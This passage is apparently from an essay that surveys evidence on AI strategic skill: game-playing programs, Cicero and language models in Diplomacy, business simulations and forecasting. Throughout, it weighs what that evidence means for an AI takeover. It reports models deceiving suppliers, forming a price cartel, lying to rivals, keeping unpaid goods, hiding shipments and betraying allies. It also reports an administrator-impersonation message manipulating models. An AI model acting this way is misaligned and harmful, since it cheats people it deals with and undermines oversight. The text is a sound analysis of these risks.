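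Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges an army and then has to find the opponent's flag. Search is impractical because there are too many possible arrangements. DeepNash, the program in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), learned through self-play with a method that aims at an approximate equilibrium, and it chose moves directly from its network without search. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash reached third place among the professional players on the Gravon games site and won nearly every match against earlier Stratego programs.

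AlphaStar depended on human games, but a newer result suggests that not every real-time strategy program has to. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for Generals.io, an online game in which players spread armies over a partly hidden map and try to capture the enemy general. The program learned through plain self-play, with a reward only for winning or losing, in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18 and came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months on the public ladder. Those scores correspond to leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points, which are comfortable but much smaller than Stockfish's lead over people at chess.

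Unlike AlphaStar's opponents, the first of those players had 256 games in which to learn the program's habits, so the result is better evidence that a program can withstand an adapting opponent, although Generals.io is a much simpler game than StarCraft. The team's simulator produced over 40 million frames of play a second on a single processor, which gave the program a great deal of practice.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

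A program that can beat every human champion can still lose most of its games to a program trained to beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program that also learned mainly by self-play and is much stronger than any person. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo.

The attacking programs won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo, not by playing Go well. The main attack leads KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and to miss the danger to that group until it is too late to save it. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could also learn it and consistently beat superhuman programs without computer help.

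Elo ratings are misleading here, as they were for the three rock-paper-scissors players. A 97% score would put the attacker about 600 Elo points above KataGo, which is itself far stronger than the world champion, yet the attacker's play would not impress a professional. KataGo seems not to have learned to handle such positions because two copies of it rarely steer each other into them during self-play.

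KataGo's developer then added positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an attacker adapted from an earlier one still won 65% of games against the version from December 2023. The developer added more positions, including some of a different trick that lures the program into giving away two stones. Another attacker, using a longer and larger ring, won 56% against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move, about 40 times the number of simulations AlphaGo Zero ran per move in training. The defence helped, since 56% is much less than 97%. But KataGo learned to deal with particular rings more than with rings in general, and nobody could be sure it would handle the next one.

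Attacks like those on KataGo could help either side in a takeover. People might defeat a brilliant AI system by finding one absurd weakness, and a mediocre AI might defeat a capable institution in the same way. In either case the attacker needs practice. Wang and colleagues could play KataGo as often as they liked, and it never learned from its losses or detected the attack. An AI's developers can practise against copies of it in the same way, at least if the copies behave in testing as they would elsewhere. An AI can't practise this way against a finance ministry, so this kind of practice favours the defenders, provided they make the effort.

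### The conditions behind the results

All of these programs had a perfect simulator. Silver and colleagues list the complete rules first among the knowledge that AlphaGo Zero received, and the program uses them to work out the position after any sequence of moves. Libratus could work out what would have happened if it had played differently, because in training it also played the other side and knew how that side would have replied. A person at a poker table never finds out, and neither does a coach company that wants to know how the regulator would have treated a different licence application. DeepNash and AlphaStar show that a program can play well without searching in a simulator during the game, but not that it can learn without one.

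The programs could also start again any number of times. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself. If entering a coach market took three years, 29 million attempts, one after another, would take 87 million years. Records of other people's attempts can replace some of this practice, as AlphaStar's first stage showed. But the 971,000 games it learned from all had the same format, with every action recorded and a known winner. Nobody has a million comparable records of market entries, let alone of attempts to outmanoeuvre governments, and the available histories leave out much of what the losers were thinking.

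Each program also had a clear score to learn from. Even in Go, this took some care. Human scoring conventions assume that the players have finished settling their borders, which beginners often don't do, so DeepMind used a more mechanical scoring rule in training and the Chinese rules for matches. None of these experiments removed the score, so they don't show how well self-play would work for a contest whose result people dispute.

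The rules also stayed the same for the program. A few weeks before AlphaStar's tests, the company behind StarCraft changed the set of maps in use. DeepMind didn't retrain the program and had it play only on the four maps that remained from the old set of seven. This was fair, since human players may also leave out some maps. The coach company couldn't avoid new licence conditions in the same way.

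The equilibrium guarantee turned out to be easier to give up than the other conditions. In Go, it did not protect KataGo, which had only approximated an unbeatable strategy, and Pluribus won at six-player poker without any guarantee. But six-player poker is unusually favorable to a program for a game with many players, because the players can't make agreements. The copies of Pluribus could not work together either, since none knew who its opponents were. Outside poker, a player who is winning has to expect the others to team up against it.

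## Diplomacy: strategy among seven players who negotiate

Most of the play in the board game Diplomacy consists of forming and breaking alliances. Seven players each control a European power just before the First World War (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey) and fight over 34 provinces called supply centres. A country can keep one army or fleet for each centre it holds, so capturing centres makes it easier to capture more, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Players can also agree to a draw, and games with a time limit end in scores based on how many centres each player holds. Meta's AI laboratory describes the game as a combination of Risk, poker and the television show *Survivor*.

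Each turn starts with private conversations, in which no promise is binding. Then all seven players reveal their units' orders at the same time. There are no dice. All units are equally strong, so an attack succeeds only if more units support it than support the defence. A unit may also support another country's attack. Most countries begin with three units and need a neighbour's help to make progress, but the neighbour may have promised the same help to the other side.

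### Why there is no unbeatable strategy to learn

A much smaller game has the same difficulty. Three people divide €100 by majority vote. Any two can split the money and leave the third with nothing, so no way of playing guarantees anybody any money. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, random play breaks even on average. A player's share depends on whether somebody wants them as a partner. The same is true in Diplomacy, because no country can hold out against the other six.

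Equilibria still exist, since Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one. But an equilibrium does not protect a player against two others who depart from it together.

Self-play also might not produce a good partner for humans in games involving cooperation, even with unlimited computing power, according to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022). Copies of a program can settle on conventions that only they share. An earlier algorithm from the same laboratory became superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy, but it played badly among several humans because it ignored what potential allies expected. For example, in Gunboat Diplomacy, the version without conversation, players often treat an early move into another country's home centre as an act of war, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). A program that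 had learned otherwise from playing with its copies could start a war by accident.

*Cognitive team models in press Diplomacy* (2026) notes that in game theory, players form and dissolve coalitions according to their shared advantage, but people's emotions and perceptions bias these choices.

### How Cicero worked

Brown, who had co-created the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus, worked with Bakhtin and others at Meta on Cicero, which played the full game, including conversation. They had records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included conversations, with 12.9 million messages. Cicero's planner chose its actions, and a separate language model wrote messages to match the plan.

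The planner first had to predict the other players. A model trained on the human games estimated how likely a person was to make each move, given the board and the conversation so far. Imitation alone is brittle, because the model may learn coincidences between what people write and what they do. The planner therefore assumed that players lean towards human habits but also towards moves that are good for them. It gave each move a probability proportional to

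τ × e^(Q/λ),

where τ is the probability from the imitation model, Q is the expected value of the move against the others' predicted moves, and λ sets how strongly habit counts.

Suppose people in some position make a cautious move 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and the cautious move is worth 0.2 and the bold one 0.3. With λ = 0.1, the cautious move gets a weight of 0.9 × e², or 6.65, and the bold move gets 0.1 × e³, or 2.01, so the planner predicts the bold move 23% of the time. With λ = 1 the prediction is 11%, close to the human rate, and with λ = 0.02 it is 94%. Each player's best move depends on the other players' moves, so the planner repeated the calculation many times and averaged the results.

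When choosing its own move, Cicero used a much smaller λ of 0.003 and picked the move with the highest Q + λ log τ. In the example, the cautious move's popularity would then offset a value difference of only about 0.007. Cicero therefore predicted that other players would follow human habits, but could depart from those habits itself for a small gain in value. The values came from self-play, in which a penalty for moving too far from human play kept the program compatible with human partners. AlphaStar's training used a similar penalty.

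The planner also had to allow for lies. It did this without a lie detector, by considering what a player would gain by breaking a promise. In one example, Cicero plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and it withdraws its own. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero expects an attack and attacks first. If England agrees on condition that France abandon Kiel and Holland, Cicero pulls back its fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

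For each message, the planner gave the language model an "intent", a planned set of moves for Cicero and the recipient. It chose the recipient's moves by picking the best ones for Cicero from those the player might plausibly make. A message might then ask Turkey for help in Bulgaria, which Turkey had some reason to give. To train the model on intents, the team labelled old messages with the moves their senders seemed to have in mind. Experts judged 93% of the resulting messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% from a model that saw neither the board nor the plan.

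Finally, Cicero filtered its messages. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test. A second check removed messages that contradicted the plan. A third estimated how much Cicero would lose if the recipient acted on what the message revealed. This mattered because Cicero generally based its messages on the moves it intended to make, so an honest message to a country it was about to attack could be disastrous. Experts preferred messages that passed the third check to those that failed it 62% of the time, a fairly small improvement over chance.

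Cicero recalculated its intentions after every message it sent or received, so by the end of a turn it could break a promise that had matched its intentions when written. It also considered conversation only in terms of the current turn's moves, and did not model how a message might affect its relationships with other players over the rest of the game.

### The league result

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents. An even split among seven players would give each 14.3%. Cicero was in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game and came second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

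The league did not tell players that one of their opponents was a program, and only one player voiced a suspicion, in a conversation after a game. Bakhtin and colleagues thought the short turns helped to hide Cicero's mistakes, and expected longer negotiations to be harder for it. The league games also don't establish whether Cicero succeeded because of its messages or its moves, since it always had both.

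### Moves or words

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They first ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven countries. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four were silent. In 60 games the three could write freely, in another 60 only messages about game actions went through, and in the last 60 each message was picked at random from an old game.

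Messages about game actions, the best condition, added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, the median country, added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6), an estimated effect 14 times as large. Neither kind of meaningful message was significantly better than random ones. But copies of Cicero share the same planner and can often predict each other without talking, so this experiment doesn't show that conversation is useless among people.

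Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with two to four humans each, and Cicero filled the other seats. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums, including some of the best, and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, or 83.3% (the paper reports 84%). The team considers this strong evidence of superhuman strategy.

But copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, Cicero would have won about 14 of the 24 games, with about a 1 in 100 chance of winning 20 or more. Counted by seat, Cicero won 20% of the time and humans at most 6%. This is still a large advantage, but much smaller than it appears from the 83%. Results also varied by country. Humans playing Austria finished with an average of 1.0 centres, against 7.9 for Cicero, while the averages for Italy were 3.9 and 4.1. The samples were small,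 with only five humans playing England.

There is other evidence that programs play strong moves. Meta's Diplodocus, which plays Diplomacy without conversation, moved into an Austrian home centre early in one game and later finished in an extremely strong position. One player quoted in *AI Finds A Way* now looks for safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia when under attack, whereas he used to put his home centres first. This is a small example of machines finding strategies that people had not already found.

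Wongkamjan and colleagues also measured persuasion and deception. Human players entered their planned moves before each conversation and marked each message they sent or received as a lie or not. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient made the suggested move but had not planned it before the conversation.

| | Humans | Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions to humans that persuaded them | 21.1% | 10.9% |
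| Suggestions to Cicero that persuaded it | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| Messages to humans that broke a commitment | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Messages that human recipients thought were lies | 7.1% | 14.4% |

The difference in persuasion is the clearest. The figures for broken commitments are less reliable, because the automatic detector was wrong about half the messages it flagged and checked only specific moves, not betrayed alliances. Cicero also deceived rarely partly because its designers had made it largely honest, so its low rate of deception is little evidence of how well a program could deceive if trained to.

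People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. But they were bad at detecting lies, and correctly identified only five in 2,276 messages between humans. People also lied to Cicero more often, in about 5% of their messages (273) compared with 2% of their messages to other humans (45). Wongkamjan and colleagues think people felt freer to lie to an opponent that would not hold a grudge, and Cicero had no lasting model of its relationships.

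This time the players knew they would face a program. On a scale where 1 means perfect identification, they scored 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end of the game. Even people playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77. These results help explain why Cicero had gone unnoticed in the league, where few people were looking for a machine.

### General-purpose language models at the board

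Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, which is tiny by current standards. In 2025 Alex Duffy and others began letting ordinary language models play the full game without special training. According to HK01's *AI玩桌遊大激鬥 15回合揭真面目*, they ran 15 games with a pool of 18 models, seven at a time, and only OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won any. In one game, o3 formed a secret alliance that stopped Gemini just short of victory. It persuaded Claude 4 Opus, a model from Anthropic, to join by promising a four-way draw, then betrayed and eliminated it. Fifteen games are too few to rank 18 models, but they show that o3 could organise a coalition against a leader and abandon it afterwards.

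*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) ran a more controlled test, in which each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score was the sum of the years survived, the centres held and any years saved by winning early. Surviving until the 1925 time limit with ten centres earned 25 + 10 = 35 points, and winning in 1920 with 18 centres earned 25 + 18 + 5 = 48. The highest scores were 41.2 for o3 and 40.6 for Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while the weakest model in the table scored 29.4. The margins of error for the top two were over three points, so the order at the top is uncertain.

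The opposition was weak and France is the easiest country, so these scores are weak evidence of how the models would play against experts. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and models often left their units standing still. When Duffy and colleagues told Devstral-Small to play aggressively, it won nine games out of ten as France instead of three. Such a test therefore partly measures how well the instructions correct a model's bad habits.

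Four models, each tested in eight games, broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi-K2) of their promises on average. Promises of support and of joint attacks failed most often, between 60% and 78% of the time. Duffy and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand which promises would restrict them most. Incompetence may also explain some of these failures, since models often get support orders wrong and the team counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

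Negotiation may even have held o3 back. It beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 with it, a margin that could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations made it reluctant to take territory from allies. In another experiment, a model had to win over opponents who all considered it an enemy. Lies worked 11% of the time, and a message disguised as an administrator's command worked 31%. The disguised message exploits a weakness of language models and would not work on a human foreign minister.

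Most newer work studies games among machines. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to choose moves and report that it surpassed Cicero with 1.5% of the training data, but programs were already good at choosing moves. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a variant set in ancient China, so any winner is a copy of the same model. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) had models play a bluffing game, Blood on the Clocktower, against each other. He was impressed by their secret schemes but saw limits in their long-term strategy.

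No skilled humans played in these contests among language models, and Duffy and colleagues list games against people as future work. The 24 games against Cicero therefore remain much better evidence of how a program fares against good players. We don't know whether a 2026 model would still be less persuasive than those players, but repeating the games with one could answer that.

### From the board to statecraft

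Unlike chess and poker, Diplomacy requires players to win help from people who are free to refuse it and may be lying. But the game's rules are fixed. Cicero's planner could work out what any set of orders would do, and nobody could buy territory, set up a court to enforce promises or invent a new kind of ship. Each country also has one player in charge throughout, so a change of government never disrupts an alliance.

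Goals may be the most important difference. In the standard game, every player wants centres and knows that the others do too. Welfare Diplomacy, a variant described in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026), keeps the map and the military orders but awards each player yearly points equal to their centres minus their units. There is no single winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible. A country with six centres and six units earns nothing, while one that disbands four units earns four points a year but becomes easy to attack. A program that had only learned to conquer would keep building armies and earn nothing. In real politics, the parties want different things, may not be sure what they want and can change their minds during the talks. A planner that scores every move by a fixed goal cannot represent these differing, uncertain and changing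 goals.

The time limits probably helped Cicero as well. Its opponents had five or ten minutes to talk to six others and write their orders, and in the 2024 games each Cicero seat sent about 205 messages, compared with 107 for each human. Foreign ministries usually have longer, and a game with days between turns would show how much of Cicero's advantage remains when people have time to think and compare notes.

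On balance, the evidence better fits the third view, that adequate strategy can be enough, than the idea that a takeover would need a master manipulator. Cicero was a less persuasive negotiator than its human opponents, but its moves were excellent and its messages were good enough to get the cooperation it needed. It still won most of the games even though people could usually tell by the end which opponents were machines. But the human players had no particular reason to unite against the machines, since every player was a rival. Governments facing an AI that was trying to take over would have such a reason, provided they agreed on what was happening.

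## How language models plan against opponents over long horizons

Cicero's planner can only play Diplomacy, but a general-purpose language model can read the briefing for an unfamiliar business and start making decisions. Since 2025, researchers have therefore been testing such models by giving them a simulated company, some money and a simulated year to run it. These tests come closer than most to what Barak and Edelman meant by a long-term goal, because a poor decision may do no visible harm for months.

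A model that does badly against opponents over a long horizon may have lost track of the situation, trusted someone who was cheating it, or understood the situation and chosen a poor plan. These failures would matter differently to an AI facing organised opponents, and they seem to be disappearing at different speeds.

### Keeping track for a year

In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine. Ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee are each easy, but a run took more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops about irrelevant things, from which they rarely recovered. Petersson found no clear link between these failures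 and when the text outgrew the amount a model can take in at once, so a lack of memory may not be the cause.

Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since replaced the test with *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model starts with $500, finds suppliers on the internet and negotiates with them by email. Over the simulated year, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. The model's score is its bank balance at the end. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of deterioration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists losing track of long tasks as a main weakness of AI agents, but the strongest models seem to have largely overcome it at this fairly simple job.

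The scores below are averages over five or six runs. They come from the leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which also reports a contest between three models running machines at the same location.

| Model | Final balance alone | Final balance against the two others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | $10,530 |
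| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 | – |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | $8,018 | – |

Newer models do not always earn more; for example, Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's balance, but no person has played the year to confirm this. The original test had only one human participant, and models have already outscored that person, according to *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025).

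An AI that lost track of things would be a poor conspirator, because its opponents could prolong the contest until it forgot a commitment or contradicted its cover story. They could not rely on this for long, however, because the weakness is fading, and an AI could also keep notes or divide a long project among copies that each handle a short part.

### Clients who cheat

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests how models deal with dishonest clients. The model runs a start-up for a simulated year with $200,000, eight employees it can't dismiss, and a market of jobs from six clients. Finishing jobs builds trust, and at full trust a client's jobs take half the work. Missing a deadline costs 35% of the advertised reward. About a third of the clients are cheats who pay well, but once the model accepts one of their jobs, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes nearly impossible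 to meet. The model is told that some clients are unreliable, but not which ones, and is advised to check their records. It sees only its last 20 turns and whatever it has written in a notebook.

The researchers had 12 models each run a simulated company three times. Only Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 finished with more than $1 million on average, and seven models lost money on average. Failure to detect clients who cheat accounted for 47% of the bankruptcies. Half the models took these clients' jobs more often than a company picking jobs at random would have, and in two-thirds of the runs the model's notebook had no list of clients to avoid.

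| Model | Average final funds | Bankrupt runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 of 3 | Rewrote its notes about 34 times a run and listed the cheats by about turn 25, but once took a job from a client on its own list |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | Repeated the same four commands every turn and failed all 12 of the cheats' jobs that it took |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 | Wrote down a rule to do one task at a time, then accepted four on the next turn |
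| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 | Noted that its money was running out, then took a job from a client for whom it had never succeeded |

Some arithmetic explains how Gemini 3 Flash survived without noticing anything. Suppose a company picks jobs at random, 32% of them come from cheats and fail, and all the others succeed. For every dollar of advertised reward, it gets

0.68 − 0.32 × 0.35 = 0.57

dollars. It loses almost half of what a careful company would earn from the same number of jobs, but it can still pay its staff if it works fast enough.

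Sonnet and Grok failed differently: they recorded the right conclusion and then acted against it, which looks more like losing track of a plan than trusting the wrong people. Sonnet's failure was partly excusable because the instructions advised running several tasks at once where possible. Taking notes was the best single predictor of success, but it was not enough. Sonnet wrote in its notebook more often than GLM-5 did and ended with less than a tenth of the money. A longer memory did not reliably help either. When He and colleagues let four models see 30, 40 or 50 turns instead of the original 20, three did best at 30, GPT-5.4 did best at 20, and all four got worse beyond their best setting.

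The 47% figure depends partly on how many cheats He and colleagues chose to put in the market. But the same weakness shows up in Vending-Bench 2, where some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much, buying soda at $2.40 a can and once paying a supplier that had already gone out of business. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier versions. A post relayed by Backlist, citing the model's system card (its developer's published report on it), lists weak resistance to hostile agents among the model's failings.

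This weakness might help people facing a power-seeking AI. They could offer it false helpers, such as a supplier of computing power who secretly works with the police. But the cheats in YC-Bench cheat on every job, so a model can find them by reading its own records. An undercover officer could be a reliable partner for two years and betray the AI once, when it matters, and its records would contain no sign of this beforehand. So even Opus 4.6, the top scorer, has not shown that it could spot a patient opponent, which people often fail to do too.

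### Choosing the plan

Models can also plan badly even when they keep track of everything and deal with nobody dishonest. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation. The player runs a battery maker for eight years. Ordinary batteries bring in about 80% of its revenue, and supercapacitors, a new technology, bring in about 20%. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts into sales of ordinary batteries almost whatever the player does. Supercapacitor sales can then grow very quickly, but only if the player has already funded several years of research with little to show for it. Ignoring supercapacitors leaves a shrinking company, but spending too much on them too early underfunds the ordinary battery business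 that funds the company.

Language models' training data may include descriptions of this exercise. When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four could explain how. The researchers therefore renamed the company, its products and its customers, and then none of the six could give useful advice from memory. For comparison, they used the first attempts of 249 MBA students taking a course on this kind of dilemma.

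The score averages total profit, total revenue, and revenue from supercapacitors in the final year, each rescaled so that the best run gets 1 and the worst 0. Early models such as GPT-3.5 did much worse than the students. By early 2025, several models beat the students' average, led by o3-mini, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-5, the full o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then fell below that average, although they are stronger on most other tests. They made high profits from the ordinary batteries but neglected the supercapacitors. GPT-5, for instance, stopped supercapacitor research because of "long lead times".

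This decline depends on how one weighs the three results. With equal weights, a run that scored 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for the new technology would lose by 0.43 to 0.60 to a run that scored 0.6 on each. If profit counted for 80% and the others for 10% each, the first run would win by 0.76 to 0.60. Allen and McDonald had not told the models what to maximise, so the newer ones may have taken profit to be the goal. The researchers then repeated the test, telling the models to concentrate on the emerging technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved a little, but they still did worse than the lighter models had done with the original instructions. The lighter models now overspent on supercapacitors and were dismissed early for losing money. A misunderstood goal therefore explains only part of the decline. None of the models balanced two aims very well once the instructions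 mentioned only one.

*Mini Amusement Parks* reports similar results for a different business. The player manages a park on a 20-by-20 grid and makes one decision each morning, such as building a ride or hiring a mechanic. An easy game lasts 50 days. A medium game lasts 100 and adds research, so the player has to decide early which attractions the park will need later. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compared models with the best human results on a public leaderboard. The strongest model, GPT-5, reached 8.8% of the human score on easy and 4.4% on medium. The comparison favors the people, who could retry each park as often as they liked and share tips. Still, people built more valuable parks in the longer game, while the models did worse.

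The models' mistakes suggest short-sightedness. Models other than GPT-5 researched the second-tier roller coaster in 14 games but could afford to build it in only one. On medium difficulty, Claude and Gemini spent over 40% of their turns waiting. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also gave the models 100 days of practice, in which they could undo moves and try again. Most did no better afterwards. In their notes, they repeated the manual or credited that day's action with results that came from the whole layout of the park.

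In one experiment, GPT-5 Nano, a small version of GPT-5, scored 0.44% on medium difficulty. It was then allowed to try five possible continuations, each four moves long, in an exact copy of the simulator and take the first move of the best one. Its score rose to 1.60%, higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model. On easy, the same method raised its score from 0.29% to 0.96%. But when a language model had to predict the consequences instead, the score fell to 0.06%. AlphaGo Zero's search also relied on an exact simulator. Without one, a planner that predicts badly may do worse by looking ahead than by not looking ahead at all.

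Language models have also had trouble with long plans in computer games designed for people. He and colleagues cite CivRealm, a test based on the strategy game Civilization, where both language models and programs trained on the game struggled with the full version. They also cite BALROG, a set of six games in which leading models had great difficulty with the longer tasks. Both tests predate the 2026 models, which may do considerably better.

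Bostrom's scenario requires an AI to prepare in secret for a long time with no visible reward. A model that cancels research because it takes too long seems badly suited to that. This bias toward the short term would be less of a handicap in Karnofsky's scenario, where AI systems mostly grow powerful by doing profitable work. The bias could also hurt the defenders. Barak and Edelman expect people to rely on AI advisers, and advisers with this bias might give a government excellent advice about this year's budget but too little about a threat six years away.

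### Rivals that answer back

Most of these simulators give the player no real opponent. Back Bay Battery represents competitors only through news items and falling prices. The cheats in YC-Bench never change their method after a model catches them, and the amusement park's guests choose at random within fixed patterns. None of the simulators has an authority that changes the rules because the player is winning, as the regulator did with the coach company.

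Vending-Bench Arena comes closer, because the rivals are other models that can cut their prices, trade with each other and send emails. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, later denied it, and sold chocolate bars at a high markup to rivals who badly needed stock. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reported that in a July 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 third with about $3,200. Opus 5 had colluded with its rivals. In its solo runs it invented bids from other suppliers to get better prices, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) treats as a warning to companies.

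In September, Andon Labs found no collusion among GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games but ended with 27% less than it had earned alone, and Opus ended with 12% less than it had earned alone. Opus and Grok finished within $200 of each other, and four games are too few to rank them with much confidence.

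These models are clearly willing to deceive, and they do it competently over a few emails. It is harder to tell whether that skill would work against organised opponents, because the game ended after a year and only the final balance counted. A lie that a supplier would discover later did not reduce that balance, whereas a company or a government remembers who lied to it and warns others.

Models have done much worse with real customers. In December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* let one Claude agent run a kiosk in the newspaper's offices, with a second agent as chief executive. Futurism reports that they started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. That trial used older models than those in the table above. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up their own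 businesses and compete to make a profit in the real world. One published tally listed 15 businesses, from funeral programmes to Christmas photographs, with 12 sales between them and losses of $18 to $503 each. Most new businesses lose money at first, so these results are weak evidence of how the businesses will end up. But they do show that a new online shop has to get people to notice it, a difficulty that the vending simulations leave out because their customers already walk past the machine.

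## How far ahead political and social events can be forecast

Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI could see further ahead than its opponents, and forecasting tournaments are the best evidence on this question. They test prediction alone, whereas success in a simulated business also requires pricing, memory and patience. They use real events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, and a model's forecasts can be compared with those of people who have long records of accuracy.

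### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one forecaster gives the coach company an 80% chance of winning a licence and another gives it 60%. If the company wins, the 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the 60% forecast scores 0.16. If it loses, the scores are 0.64 and 0.36. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

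Even an ideal forecaster doesn't average zero. If the available evidence makes an event's chance q, a forecast of p scores on average

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Good judgement shrinks the first term by bringing p closer to q. The second term comes from chance, and is 0.16 for an event with q = 0.2. More thinking can't reduce it, but new evidence can, by moving q towards 0 or 1.

People vary a lot in how far ahead they can forecast political events. Tetlock, whose advice Barak and Edelman cite, collected political experts' forecasts for about two decades and found that they often did no better than chance. His later tournaments identified superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead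 as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. If errors doubled every month, superforecasters would need a starting error 2⁸, or 256, times smaller to gain those extra eight months. They surely don't know the present that much better than other people, so political uncertainty probably grows more slowly than that. Even so, Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that his experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by five years out.

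### Likely parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems against superforecasters on dataset questions and market questions. Software generates the dataset questions from records such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events.

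In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models and searches for up-to-date news. Tests of whether the systems were as accurate as the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI's and between 0.14 and 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but a modest gap in either direction could easily produce them too.

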